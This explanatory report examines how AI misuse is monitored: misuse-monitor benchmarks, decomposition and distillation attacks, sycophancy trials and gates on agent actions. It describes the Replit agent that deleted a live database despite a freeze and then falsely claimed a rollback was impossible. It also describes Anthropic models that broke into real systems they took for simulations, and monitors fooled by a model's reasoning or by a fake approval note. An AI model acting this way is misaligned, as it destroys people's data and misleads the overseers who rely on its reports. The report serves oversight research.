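*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) compared 17 versions of such monitors on about 6,200 simulated conversations between users and agents. These included 582 harmful tasks split into a median of seven requests, 583 harmless conversations for comparison, and 2,828 conversations built around prompt injection. A typical monitor is a language model that rates how suspicious each new message is on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers set the thresholds so that at most 10% of harmless conversations triggered an alarm.

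They also measured whether the alarm came at a useful time. In one example, an agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. The "harm window" runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completes the attacker's goal, which in this example is from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls inside the window. For split tasks, the median window was ten messages long.

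These are the results for four monitors that used the same model, Gemma 4:

| What the monitor does | Split tasks: caught | Split tasks: caught in the window | Injections: caught | Injections: caught in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judges the current message alone** | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| **Reads everything, judges the purpose of the requests** | 96% | 17% | none within the limit | |
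| **Reads everything, judges the agent's latest action** | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| **Picks out suspicious passages, then judges those** | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Reading the history helps, but results also depend on what the monitor evaluates. The monitor that evaluated the purpose of the requests did very well on split tasks, but its false alarm rate on prompt injection was at least 63% at every threshold. The monitor that evaluated actions handled both split tasks and prompt injection.

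The low timing figures are less worrying than they look, because most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often while the agent was preparing for the harm. A company may not mind an early warning. When Pramod and colleagues allowed alarms up to four messages before the window, the share caught in time rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. But they chose the timing thresholds on the same conversations they used for the test. With thresholds from separate data, the timing figures for split tasks fell by about 12 points on average.

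Early alarms are a bigger problem when no harm would have followed. The researchers copied harmful conversations and changed each copy so that the agent refuses where it would first have done something harmful. Monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most models. Some of those users had bad intentions, but the agent's refusal had already stopped them.

A false-alarm rate of 10% would also be far too high for a large service. The monitor that saw only the current message still caught 78% of the split tasks, which suggests many of them weren't very well disguised. One model wrote all the conversations and none of the attackers adapted to the monitor, so a determined attacker would probably evade detection more often.

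### Three visitors or one

All of these monitors need the history in one place. Dana could have split the three questions across three accounts, or across chatbots from three different companies.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove how much this matters in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. The chatbot's records are identical whether three unrelated visitors each ask one of Dana's questions or Dana asks all three from accounts that nobody can connect. Any monitor that relies on those records must therefore treat both cases the same way. It either blocks three honest visitors or lets Dana find the judge. Even a model that understood perfectly what each answer could contribute to an attack wouldn't help, because the records don't show who puts the answers together.

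In the proof, the monitor has unlimited computing power and the full history of every account, but no other evidence, such as verified identities or knowledge of what people do with the answers.

A defence can still sometimes work if attackers get only one attempt. Suppose the honest people who ask for sensitive pieces are mostly long-standing customers, while attackers use new accounts. The company can then refuse those pieces to new accounts while turning away few honest customers. This advantage disappears if honest customers also use new accounts.

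Suppose a monitor can't distinguish an attacker's requests from honest ones and may block only 1% of honest requests. It then blocks 1% of the attacker's requests too, so an attack split into four requests succeeds on the first attempt 96% of the time (0.99⁴). If the blocks are random and the attacker can retry each request once, the success rate rises to 99.96%. More generally, Sun and colleagues prove that for any fixed low limit on wrongly blocked requests, the attacker's success rate approaches 100% as the number of retries grows.

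The test used 91 tasks made of 365 pieces, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A defence was allowed to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten defences tested either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task the defences hadn't seen, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all of them by the second. An attacker who learned from which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who used a fixed approach.

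### Copying a model from millions of answers

Distillation, the copying of a model by mass questioning, works on the same principle. A distiller can train a rival model on millions of answers, even though each one reveals almost nothing about how to build it. Distillers leave far more evidence than Dana does because they need so many answers.

For the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on evidence about the accounts. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, though Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as a single operation because it used several types of account. The traffic Anthropic attributes to MiniMax matched that company's public product plans, and nearly half of it moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

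Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives figures for later campaigns, from which one can calculate how busy the average account was:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alibaba, busiest day** | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| **Zhipu, ten days** | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| **Moonshot, ten days** | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

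A rate limit might have caught the busiest of these accounts, but many office workers send more than six requests a day. A classifier wouldn't have found much to flag in Moonshot's requests either, because they were ordinary questions. According to Anthropic, they came from Moonshot's own customers, who believed they were using its Kimi model. Moonshot passed the questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

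Other campaigns did leave signs in the text. Alibaba's operators included in every request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, which is especially valuable for training. Anthropic has classifiers to detect such attempts. It also tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic soon moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

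Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the update, describes several of them. New developer accounts can no longer edit the earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers did to extract hidden reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face stricter usage limits. Anthropic also charges for requests blocked by its most accurate filters, those with false-alarm rates under 0.1%. This makes retries expensive. The defences in the tests by Sun and colleagues failed because retries were free.

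Another method makes the answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. 许 reports that Anthropic found a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a standard programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Summaries make distillation less effective, but the resulting model is still good at programming.

The reduction of 90 to 99 percent is impressive, but it can include only the distillation that Anthropic can measure. Distillers may also still get enough exchanges to improve their models. A 90 percent cut to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the three campaigns disclosed in February collected in total. Anthropic says that distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

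Some copying never shows up in monitoring as a campaign. SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from middlemen whose customers had asked the questions for their own purposes. According to the advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI, some resellers also automatically disguise who sent a request.

### Knowing who is asking

The obvious response is to find out who the customers are. The proof by Sun and colleagues applies only when the company can't link the accounts, and their possible remedies include checking identities reliably and making new ones harder to obtain. If all three of Dana's questions came under one verified name, a monitor could read them together.

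Anthropic already does some of this. It can require proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that don't provide that proof. Its 30-day record of Fable 5 traffic gives monitors a longer history to search. The information sharing that the three US agencies recommend would help expose campaigns spread across several companies.

These measures make attacks harder and would stop many careless attackers. But an identity check doesn't show who will use the answer. Dana could get two friends to ask one question each under their real names. Distillers also use login keys stolen from legitimate companies, so the records point to an innocent customer. A patient attacker could also get around these measures by spacing the questions more than 30 days apart, unless the company kept some other record of the earlier ones.

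The main objection is privacy. To catch a few attackers, a company has to store and link the questions of a great many innocent people, including those who ask about an illness, a violent partner or a dishonest employer and have good reason to stay anonymous. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn that its false alarms are an ethical problem as well as a technical one.

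Anthropic's September report shows how much an investigation can reveal. The conversations that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on contained live passwords for a Russian government database, a technology company's internal plans, and camera footage data that someone was using to track one person in Chengdu. Anthropic reasonably presents this as evidence that the two laboratories mistreated their customers. But Anthropic's investigators also learned what those customers were working on, even though the customers had never agreed to deal with Anthropic.

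Companies can investigate distillation less intrusively than this, because payment details, timing and network addresses reveal a lot about a campaign before anyone reads a conversation. The agencies' advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A customer wrongly suspected would then get worse answers without knowing it.

When someone asks only a few questions, payment and timing data reveal very little. A monitor has to read the questions to work out what they add up to, and it has to read everyone's, since nobody knows in advance whose questions matter. A company could limit the intrusion by requiring identification only for the most sensitive subjects. Most people could then stay anonymous, but a student with an innocent question about one of those subjects would have to give a name or go without an answer.

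## Conversations that change a person over weeks

A chatbot can also do harm when nobody is attacking anything. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised virtually any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days after the rollout began.

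Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with people and validate them whether or not they are right. A content filter has little basis for blocking a message like "You were right to stand up to your sister", because it may be good advice and the filter has no information about the sister. The concern is the effect on someone who receives such messages several times a week for months.

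### The tests that GPT-4o passed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before it launched a new version of its model. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally gave good results. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no launch test specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the automated and A/B test results and launched it.

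OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it also measured what people liked at the time.

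OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has an entire section on the subject.

OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version of the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests, take hands-on testers more seriously, and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned an opt-in early testing phase for users, and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

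OpenAI noticed the problem within days because the flattery was so blatant. A milder version might have stayed in place much longer. OpenAI withdrew the update because of how the model talked, not because of any measured effect on users' lives, since four days was too short to measure an effect that takes weeks.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Measuring such an effect requires comparing people who used a flattering chatbot with similar people who didn't. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total, each with a plan published in advance. In the longest, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three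 weeks. All three chatbots used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with different instructions.

These are the main differences between the flattering and neutral groups. The last column gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among people:

| Outcome | Flattering compared with neutral | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| **Preference for friends and family over the chatbot for advice** | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
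| **Satisfaction with social interactions** | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| **Time spent with other people** | No significant difference | −0.03 |
| **Feeling understood by other people** | No significant difference | −0.08 |
| **Intellectual humility** | No significant difference | 0.01 |
| **Rating oneself above the average person** | No significant difference | 0.06 |

A *d* of 0.2 is small. If the scores follow a bell curve and you pick one person at random from each group, the one with the flattering chatbot will be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect on three of their four primary outcomes, and they had listed social satisfaction as exploratory. They also chose topics where flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect in ordinary use may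 be smaller. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a conflict didn't make participants blame the other person more.

Still, the effect on social satisfaction is worth taking seriously because it appeared after only 12 conversations. The effects on the primary outcomes were no stronger among people with few social ties. If a product has hundreds of millions of users, a small shift in the average user could matter more than a large shift in a few.

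In another of the five studies, 500 participants tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. In the three-week trial, people felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot, even though it kept no memory between sessions. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction. A company that asked these users how they felt about the chatbot would have seen good scores throughout the three weeks, even though they were less satisfied with other people than the neutral group was.

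### Four weeks of ChatGPT

An earlier trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI had more mixed results (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

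On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence of an effect from chatbots, because everyone in the trial used one and the time of year could explain both. At the same level of use, the voice groups were a little less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than the text group, but these differences faded among heavy users. Participants assigned personal topics were less dependent but slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics freely.

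In the clearest pattern, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign how much each person used it. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone who had a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more because of it.

### How a rational user can end up wrong

These average effects are small, but some people have developed outlandish beliefs during long chatbot conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project. In one, an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

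It's tempting to assume that such people reason badly. Chandra and colleagues built a simulation to see whether someone who updates their beliefs perfectly, by the rules of probability, could go the same way. Suppose a vaccine is safe, but the user starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that the vaccine is safe says so 70% of the time.
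2. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it flatters, which means it gives whatever report best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents one if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

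By Bayes' rule, each report of danger multiplies the user's odds that the vaccine is dangerous by

(3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5,

and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. From even odds, the user reaches 99% confidence in the danger after 12 more reports of danger than of safety, since 1.5¹² is about 130 and 99% requires odds of 99 to 1.

The drift comes from the link between the first and third steps. After one report of danger, the user is 60% sure the danger is real and so more likely to voice that fear in the next round. A flattering chatbot then supports the fear, which makes the user voice it even more often. The chatbot has no aim of convincing anyone, and it would have supported the opposite opinion if the user had started with that.

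Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of flattery. The user almost never became 99% sure of the falsehood when the chatbot never flattered, but did so in about half the conversations when it always flattered. Flattery in even one reply out of ten made this outcome significantly more common. A 2025 study they cite put the actual rate of flattery at 50% to 70% in the leading models of the time.

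They then tried two remedies. The first, stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In the model, at least one of two true pieces of evidence points to danger 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for a random pick, so a chatbot that flatters a worried user can usually find true evidence to support the worry. A filter that checked every claim for truth would pass the entire conversation. If the chatbot always flatters, then once the user is more than about 71% sure of the danger, the next report is more likely than not to make them surer. Three more misleading reports than accurate ones are enough to bring an undecided user to that point.

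The second remedy was to warn users that the chatbot might flatter them, so they tried to estimate how often it did. This also helped a lot, but when the chatbot flattered in 10% to 50% of replies, users still reached false certainty more often than with an honest chatbot. Above 50%, they usually noticed the flattery. With both remedies together, false certainty was still more common than with an honest chatbot when 20% or more of replies were flattering, probably because true statements selected to flatter are harder to recognise as flattery than invented ones.

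The simulated user is "ideal" only in a narrow sense. They never ask a doctor, read a newspaper or talk to a friend, any of which could break the loop. Real people can do all of these, but in one study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had just talked to a flattering chatbot felt less need to discuss the problem further (*d* = 0.26). The simulation doesn't estimate how often such loops occur in real life, but its results make it hard to argue that only careless thinkers are at risk.

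### Manipulative wording and changed minds

Nobody in this simulation intends the drift, whereas a manipulator tries to change a person's mind by getting around their judgement. A company might hope to detect both drift and manipulation by looking for manipulative language.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether manipulative wording and actual influence go together. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, while the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative techniques in half of these conversations,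 and in the other half gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

The researchers measured effects by asking people for their views again and giving them a chance to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. They measured wording separately, using another language model to check the policy conversations for eight techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

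When instructed to manipulate, Gemini used at least one of these techniques in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% without the instructions. But on policy, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views or agreed to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards. The instructions did make a difference in some other cases, such as getting people to reverse their choice of supplement. Without them, the chatbot was worse than the cards at strengthening the views of people who already leaned its way on supplements.

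Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's views, while disparaging other people was correlated with more. These correlations are tentative because the researchers didn't correct for how many they tested. If they hold up, a filter that blocks appeals to fear would mostly stop attempts that weren't changing people's views.

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, classifiers rated 47% of ChatGPT's messages as empathetic in the text version and 29% in the neutral voice version. The text version also reminded people of the value of human connection more often than either voice version did. Someone who compared only the wording would probably have judged the text version safer, but the text group ended up more dependent on the chatbot than the neutral voice group at the same level of use.

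These results suggest that a company can't measure a chatbot's influence on people by counting suspicious phrases. They don't measure unintended drift over weeks, because both versions of Gemini had a hidden goal and each participant had only one conversation.

### Classifiers that read whole conversations

A filter on single messages is still useful for catching a reply that encourages suicide, but a classifier that reads the whole conversation has more evidence for detecting harms that develop slowly.

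*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from the real transcripts of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, and had newer models answer each user message. GPT-5.1 then checked the answers for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or professing love. GPT-4o gave delusional answers 50.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 15.6%, but newer and larger models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed romantic and similar behaviours in 27.0% of answers, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers chose conversations that had already gone wrong.

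Conversation length also mattered. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A safety test that uses short conversations could therefore make a model look safer than it is. However, extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy in an analysis that separated length from the chatbot's earlier behaviour.

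The judge matched human ratings 77.9% of the time. That may be good enough for comparing models, but a company that used the judge to intervene in live conversations would make many mistakes.

*DelusionEval* examines what the chatbot writes. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at the user's side. They checked 114 conversations, donated by 110 adults from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, for 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance. This is reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgement. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm to the user or their relationships appeared in only 10.5%.

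That is 72 conversations with a warning sign and 12 with visible harm. If a company had flagged all 72, at least 60 of the flagged conversations would have shown no visible harm, though some of the people in them may have been harmed in ways that never came up in the chat. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring patterns, with stronger measures only as the signs accumulate. This makes sense because a mild first response, such as a gentle question, does little damage when the flag is wrong.

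Open models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well in at least one set-up, but it's unclear how well they would detect behaviours that few users showed.

Most of this material also covers too short a time to show a change over weeks. Of the 63 people whose records had usable dates, half had histories spanning a couple of hours or less. To follow people for longer, a company would have to keep and read their conversations, as monitors of misuse histories do, and these are some of the most private conversations people have.

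### Break reminders and time limits

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, an operator that knows a user is a minor must by default show a reminder to take a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. This safeguard doesn't depend on reading the conversation. The law also requires a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

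California has since gone further. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill because it might have led to an effective ban on children's use of chatbots (DLA Piper, 2025).

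A reminder every three hours is a very loose limit. If the clock restarts with each conversation, a teenager could talk to a chatbot for two hours and 50 minutes every night for a month, 85 hours in all, without seeing a reminder. The heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The flattering chatbot had its effect in conversations of at most 20 turns, four times a week, so a time limit strict enough to prevent that effect would be close to a ban.

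A stricter limit would also stop people whom the chatbot is helping. The limit measures exposure, so an hour spent rehearsing a difficult talk with a parent counts the same as an hour of hearing that the parent is always wrong. Nguyen and colleagues cite users who credit companion chatbots with easing their loneliness or suicidal thoughts. They also cite users of the companion app Soulmate, some of whom reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when it shut down. Cutting someone off during a crisis could be worse than letting the conversation continue.

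### Why the effect is so hard to monitor

A company can count tokens or outgoing data on its own machines, but it has no similar way to measure changes in what a user believes or what they want from their friends. It could regularly ask users about their wellbeing.

Suppose Maya has talked to a chatbot every evening for a month and now sees her friends less. The chatbot may be the cause, or she may have turned to it because of a breakup that also made her withdraw. Her answers to a questionnaire can't show which, because nobody knows how the month would have gone without the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect on social satisfaction of 0.19 points out of 7, which is probably less than the difference between one person's good and bad days. A trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

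Maya may not notice the change herself. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that long use of such systems can reshape a person's emotional responses while those responses still feel authentic. If so, she could honestly answer that everything is fine, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on self-reports. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't measure how often this happens.

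A model could also estimate users' wellbeing from what they write. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, support developing such measures but warn that poorly validated ones are only weak approximations of wellbeing. A company that kept a running estimate of every user's loneliness would also hold extremely sensitive data, which it could use to keep lonely people talking.

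Even an accurate measure would detect the harm only after some of it had happened. OpenAI restored its old model in about a day, but a user who has drifted away from a friend over two months can't restore the friendship as easily.

### Trials before release and panels of users

Randomised trials before release avoid several of these problems. Researchers assign the new model at random, so breakups and bad winters should affect both groups about equally, and the participants have agreed to answer personal questions. The questions should be about their sleep, friendships and decisions, since asking whether they like the chatbot would repeat the mistake of the A/B test.

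A trial like the one by Ibrahim and colleagues takes three weeks, which is manageable for major updates. OpenAI released five for GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. Such a trial would be too slow for every small change to a model's instructions.

Trials are much worse at finding rare harms. If a model seriously harms one user in 1,000, an average-sized group in the three-week trial (341 people) has a 71% chance of containing no such case. Among a billion users, the same rate would mean a million people harmed. Researchers also can't ethically give a flattering chatbot to people in crisis to see what happens. Mitchell and colleagues point out that participants who know someone is recording them may behave differently, and some drop out. In the three-week trial, 15.7% of those with a chatbot didn't complete all 12 sessions.

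A panel could follow people for longer and in more ordinary use. A company would recruit several thousand users who agree to answer questions every few months, and give each update to a random half of them a few weeks before the rest. Even after release, this would preserve some of the advantages of a trial.

The main difficulty is who would join. In the survey that supplied Nguyen and colleagues' conversations, 167 of 303 users agreed to share their chats, and 37 of those sent only screenshots. People who are ashamed of how much they depend on a chatbot may be the least willing to take part. OpenAI's optional testing phase could have the opposite problem of attracting enthusiasts. The size of the panel also matters. A panel of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one person affected by a harm that occurs in one user in 1,000, but one or two cases would not be enough to tell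 whether the chatbot caused the harm.

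## A harmless-looking command that destroys real data

A coding agent can delete a company's records in seconds. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, where users describe the app they want in plain language and an AI agent writes and runs the code. After about nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

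### Eleven warnings in capital letters

Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to SaaStr, he gave this instruction eleven times in capital letters. Then a database query returned no results, and the agent ran "npm run db:push", a routine command that updates a database's structure to match an app's code. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent's later explanation that it had "panicked".

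The command did so much damage because Replit used a single database for previews, testing and live data. SaaStr admits it never thought to check for this.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. According to heise online, Lemkin described the app as a demo with real data and put the loss at about 100 hours of work. The lasting damage was therefore fairly small, but could have been much worse if Lemkin had believed the agent.

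Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases, improved its restore function, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. In a post quoted in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, and promised to fix that and refund Lemkin.

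None of this enforced the freeze. On July 20, Lemkin wrote that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a freeze and that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds later, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four similar cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online.

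| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| **Claude Mythos 5** | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| **Unreleased research model** | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
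| **Early version of Claude Opus 4.6** | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic also reran the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, but the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

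Anthropic initially said that its models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on the models' statements about their own beliefs. The Replit agent's statement that it panicked is likewise weak evidence of why it ran the command.

These incidents also took a long time to detect. On July 30, Anthropic reported that it had found three of them by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

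### One command, two databases

Replit's current set-up shows why a command's wording isn't enough to judge whether it is safe. According to Replit's documentation, an app finds its database through a setting called DATABASE_URL, which points to the development database while someone is building the app and to the production database in the published app. A command that deletes everything at DATABASE_URL is therefore routine cleanup during development, but it would destroy real data if run in the published app.

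A filter that checks only the command must treat both cases the same way. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 such commands, 998 on test databases and two on live ones. Blocking them all would raise 998 false alarms, and allowing them all would destroy two live databases. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the harmful and harmless commands are identical.

The filter needs information about the setting. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested this with 123 pairs of identical actions. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted tool output. A judge that sees only the action can only guess which one is unauthorised. Given the context, a model with 3 billion parameters did little better than guessing, ranking 56.1% of the pairs correctly, while one with 7 billion ranked 96.7% correctly.

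The information also has to come from a source that the agent can't distort. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact, and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harming nobody. For a database command, a safer source is the address the command will actually reach.

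Content filters would have been more effective in Anthropic's cases than in Replit's. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, but the tests ran without them. A long attempt to break into a computer looks like an attack whether or not the target is real, but the command that emptied Lemkin's database looks like ordinary programming.

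The spending caps that stop runaway bills don't help here, because a single deletion costs almost nothing. A rate limit doesn't help either, because it has to allow at least one call, and one call can delete the data. Even a fast alarm may come too late. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports founder Jer Crane's account that in April 2026 an agent at his company, PocketOS, deleted three months of customer data in nine seconds.

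### Which rules a gate can enforce

A pre-execution gate avoids this delay by deciding whether to allow each action before it takes effect. In July 2026, Ray set out which rules such a gate can enforce perfectly, meaning that it blocks every violation and never interferes with an agent that is following the rule.

Ray's theorem gives two necessary conditions. First, every violation must become definite at a particular step, after which nothing the agent does can correct it. Second, the gate must be able to determine, from the actions so far and the facts available to it, whether the next action would be that step.

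The first condition matters because a gate that never interferes with compliant behaviour can't stop a violation that never becomes definite. At every step, the agent could still go on to comply, so the gate has to allow each one, and therefore the whole violation.

**A daily cap on transfers.** Suppose an agent may send each recipient at most $1,000 a day. The gate keeps one running total per recipient and allows a transfer only if

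amount already sent today + new amount ≤ $1,000.

If the agent has sent a supplier $600 and then $300, the gate refuses another $200 but allows $100. It doesn't count the refused transfer, since no money moved. The gate needs a clock that the agent can't change, but it doesn't need information about why the agent is making a payment. It enforces the rule exactly as written, so the agent could still send $1,000 each to 50 recipients. If the company wants to prevent that, it needs a second cap on the total across all recipients.

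**No personal data to strangers.** This violation also happens at a definite step, when the agent sends the email. The gate can check the recipient against an approved list, but it needs a fallible judge, usually another model, to decide whether the email contains personal data, so its guarantee can be no more reliable than that judge.

Ray had 23 models judge 97 harmless tasks and 35 harmful goals from AgentDojo. A random harmful item scored higher than a random harmless one 66% to 86% of the time, depending on the judge. When Ray set the thresholds to guarantee at most 5% misses, every judge had to block everything. Even a perfect judge would have had to, because each threshold was based on only half of the harmful items, and with 17 or 18 examples the method can't guarantee a miss rate below about 5.3%. At a 10% target, one of the better judges missed 1% of the harmful items but blocked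 78% of the harmless ones.

Small error rates also add up. If a judge misses 5% of violations and its errors are independent, an agent that attempts ten violations will get at least one through about 40% of the time. An attacker can also raise the miss rate. In another of Ray's tests, a short note claiming that an administrator had approved the action raised it by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges.

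**Every payment is eventually confirmed.** No gate can enforce this rule. However old a payment is, its confirmation could still arrive at the next step, so a violation is never definite. The gate can't reverse the payment later, and refusing it at the start would also block agents that would have confirmed it.

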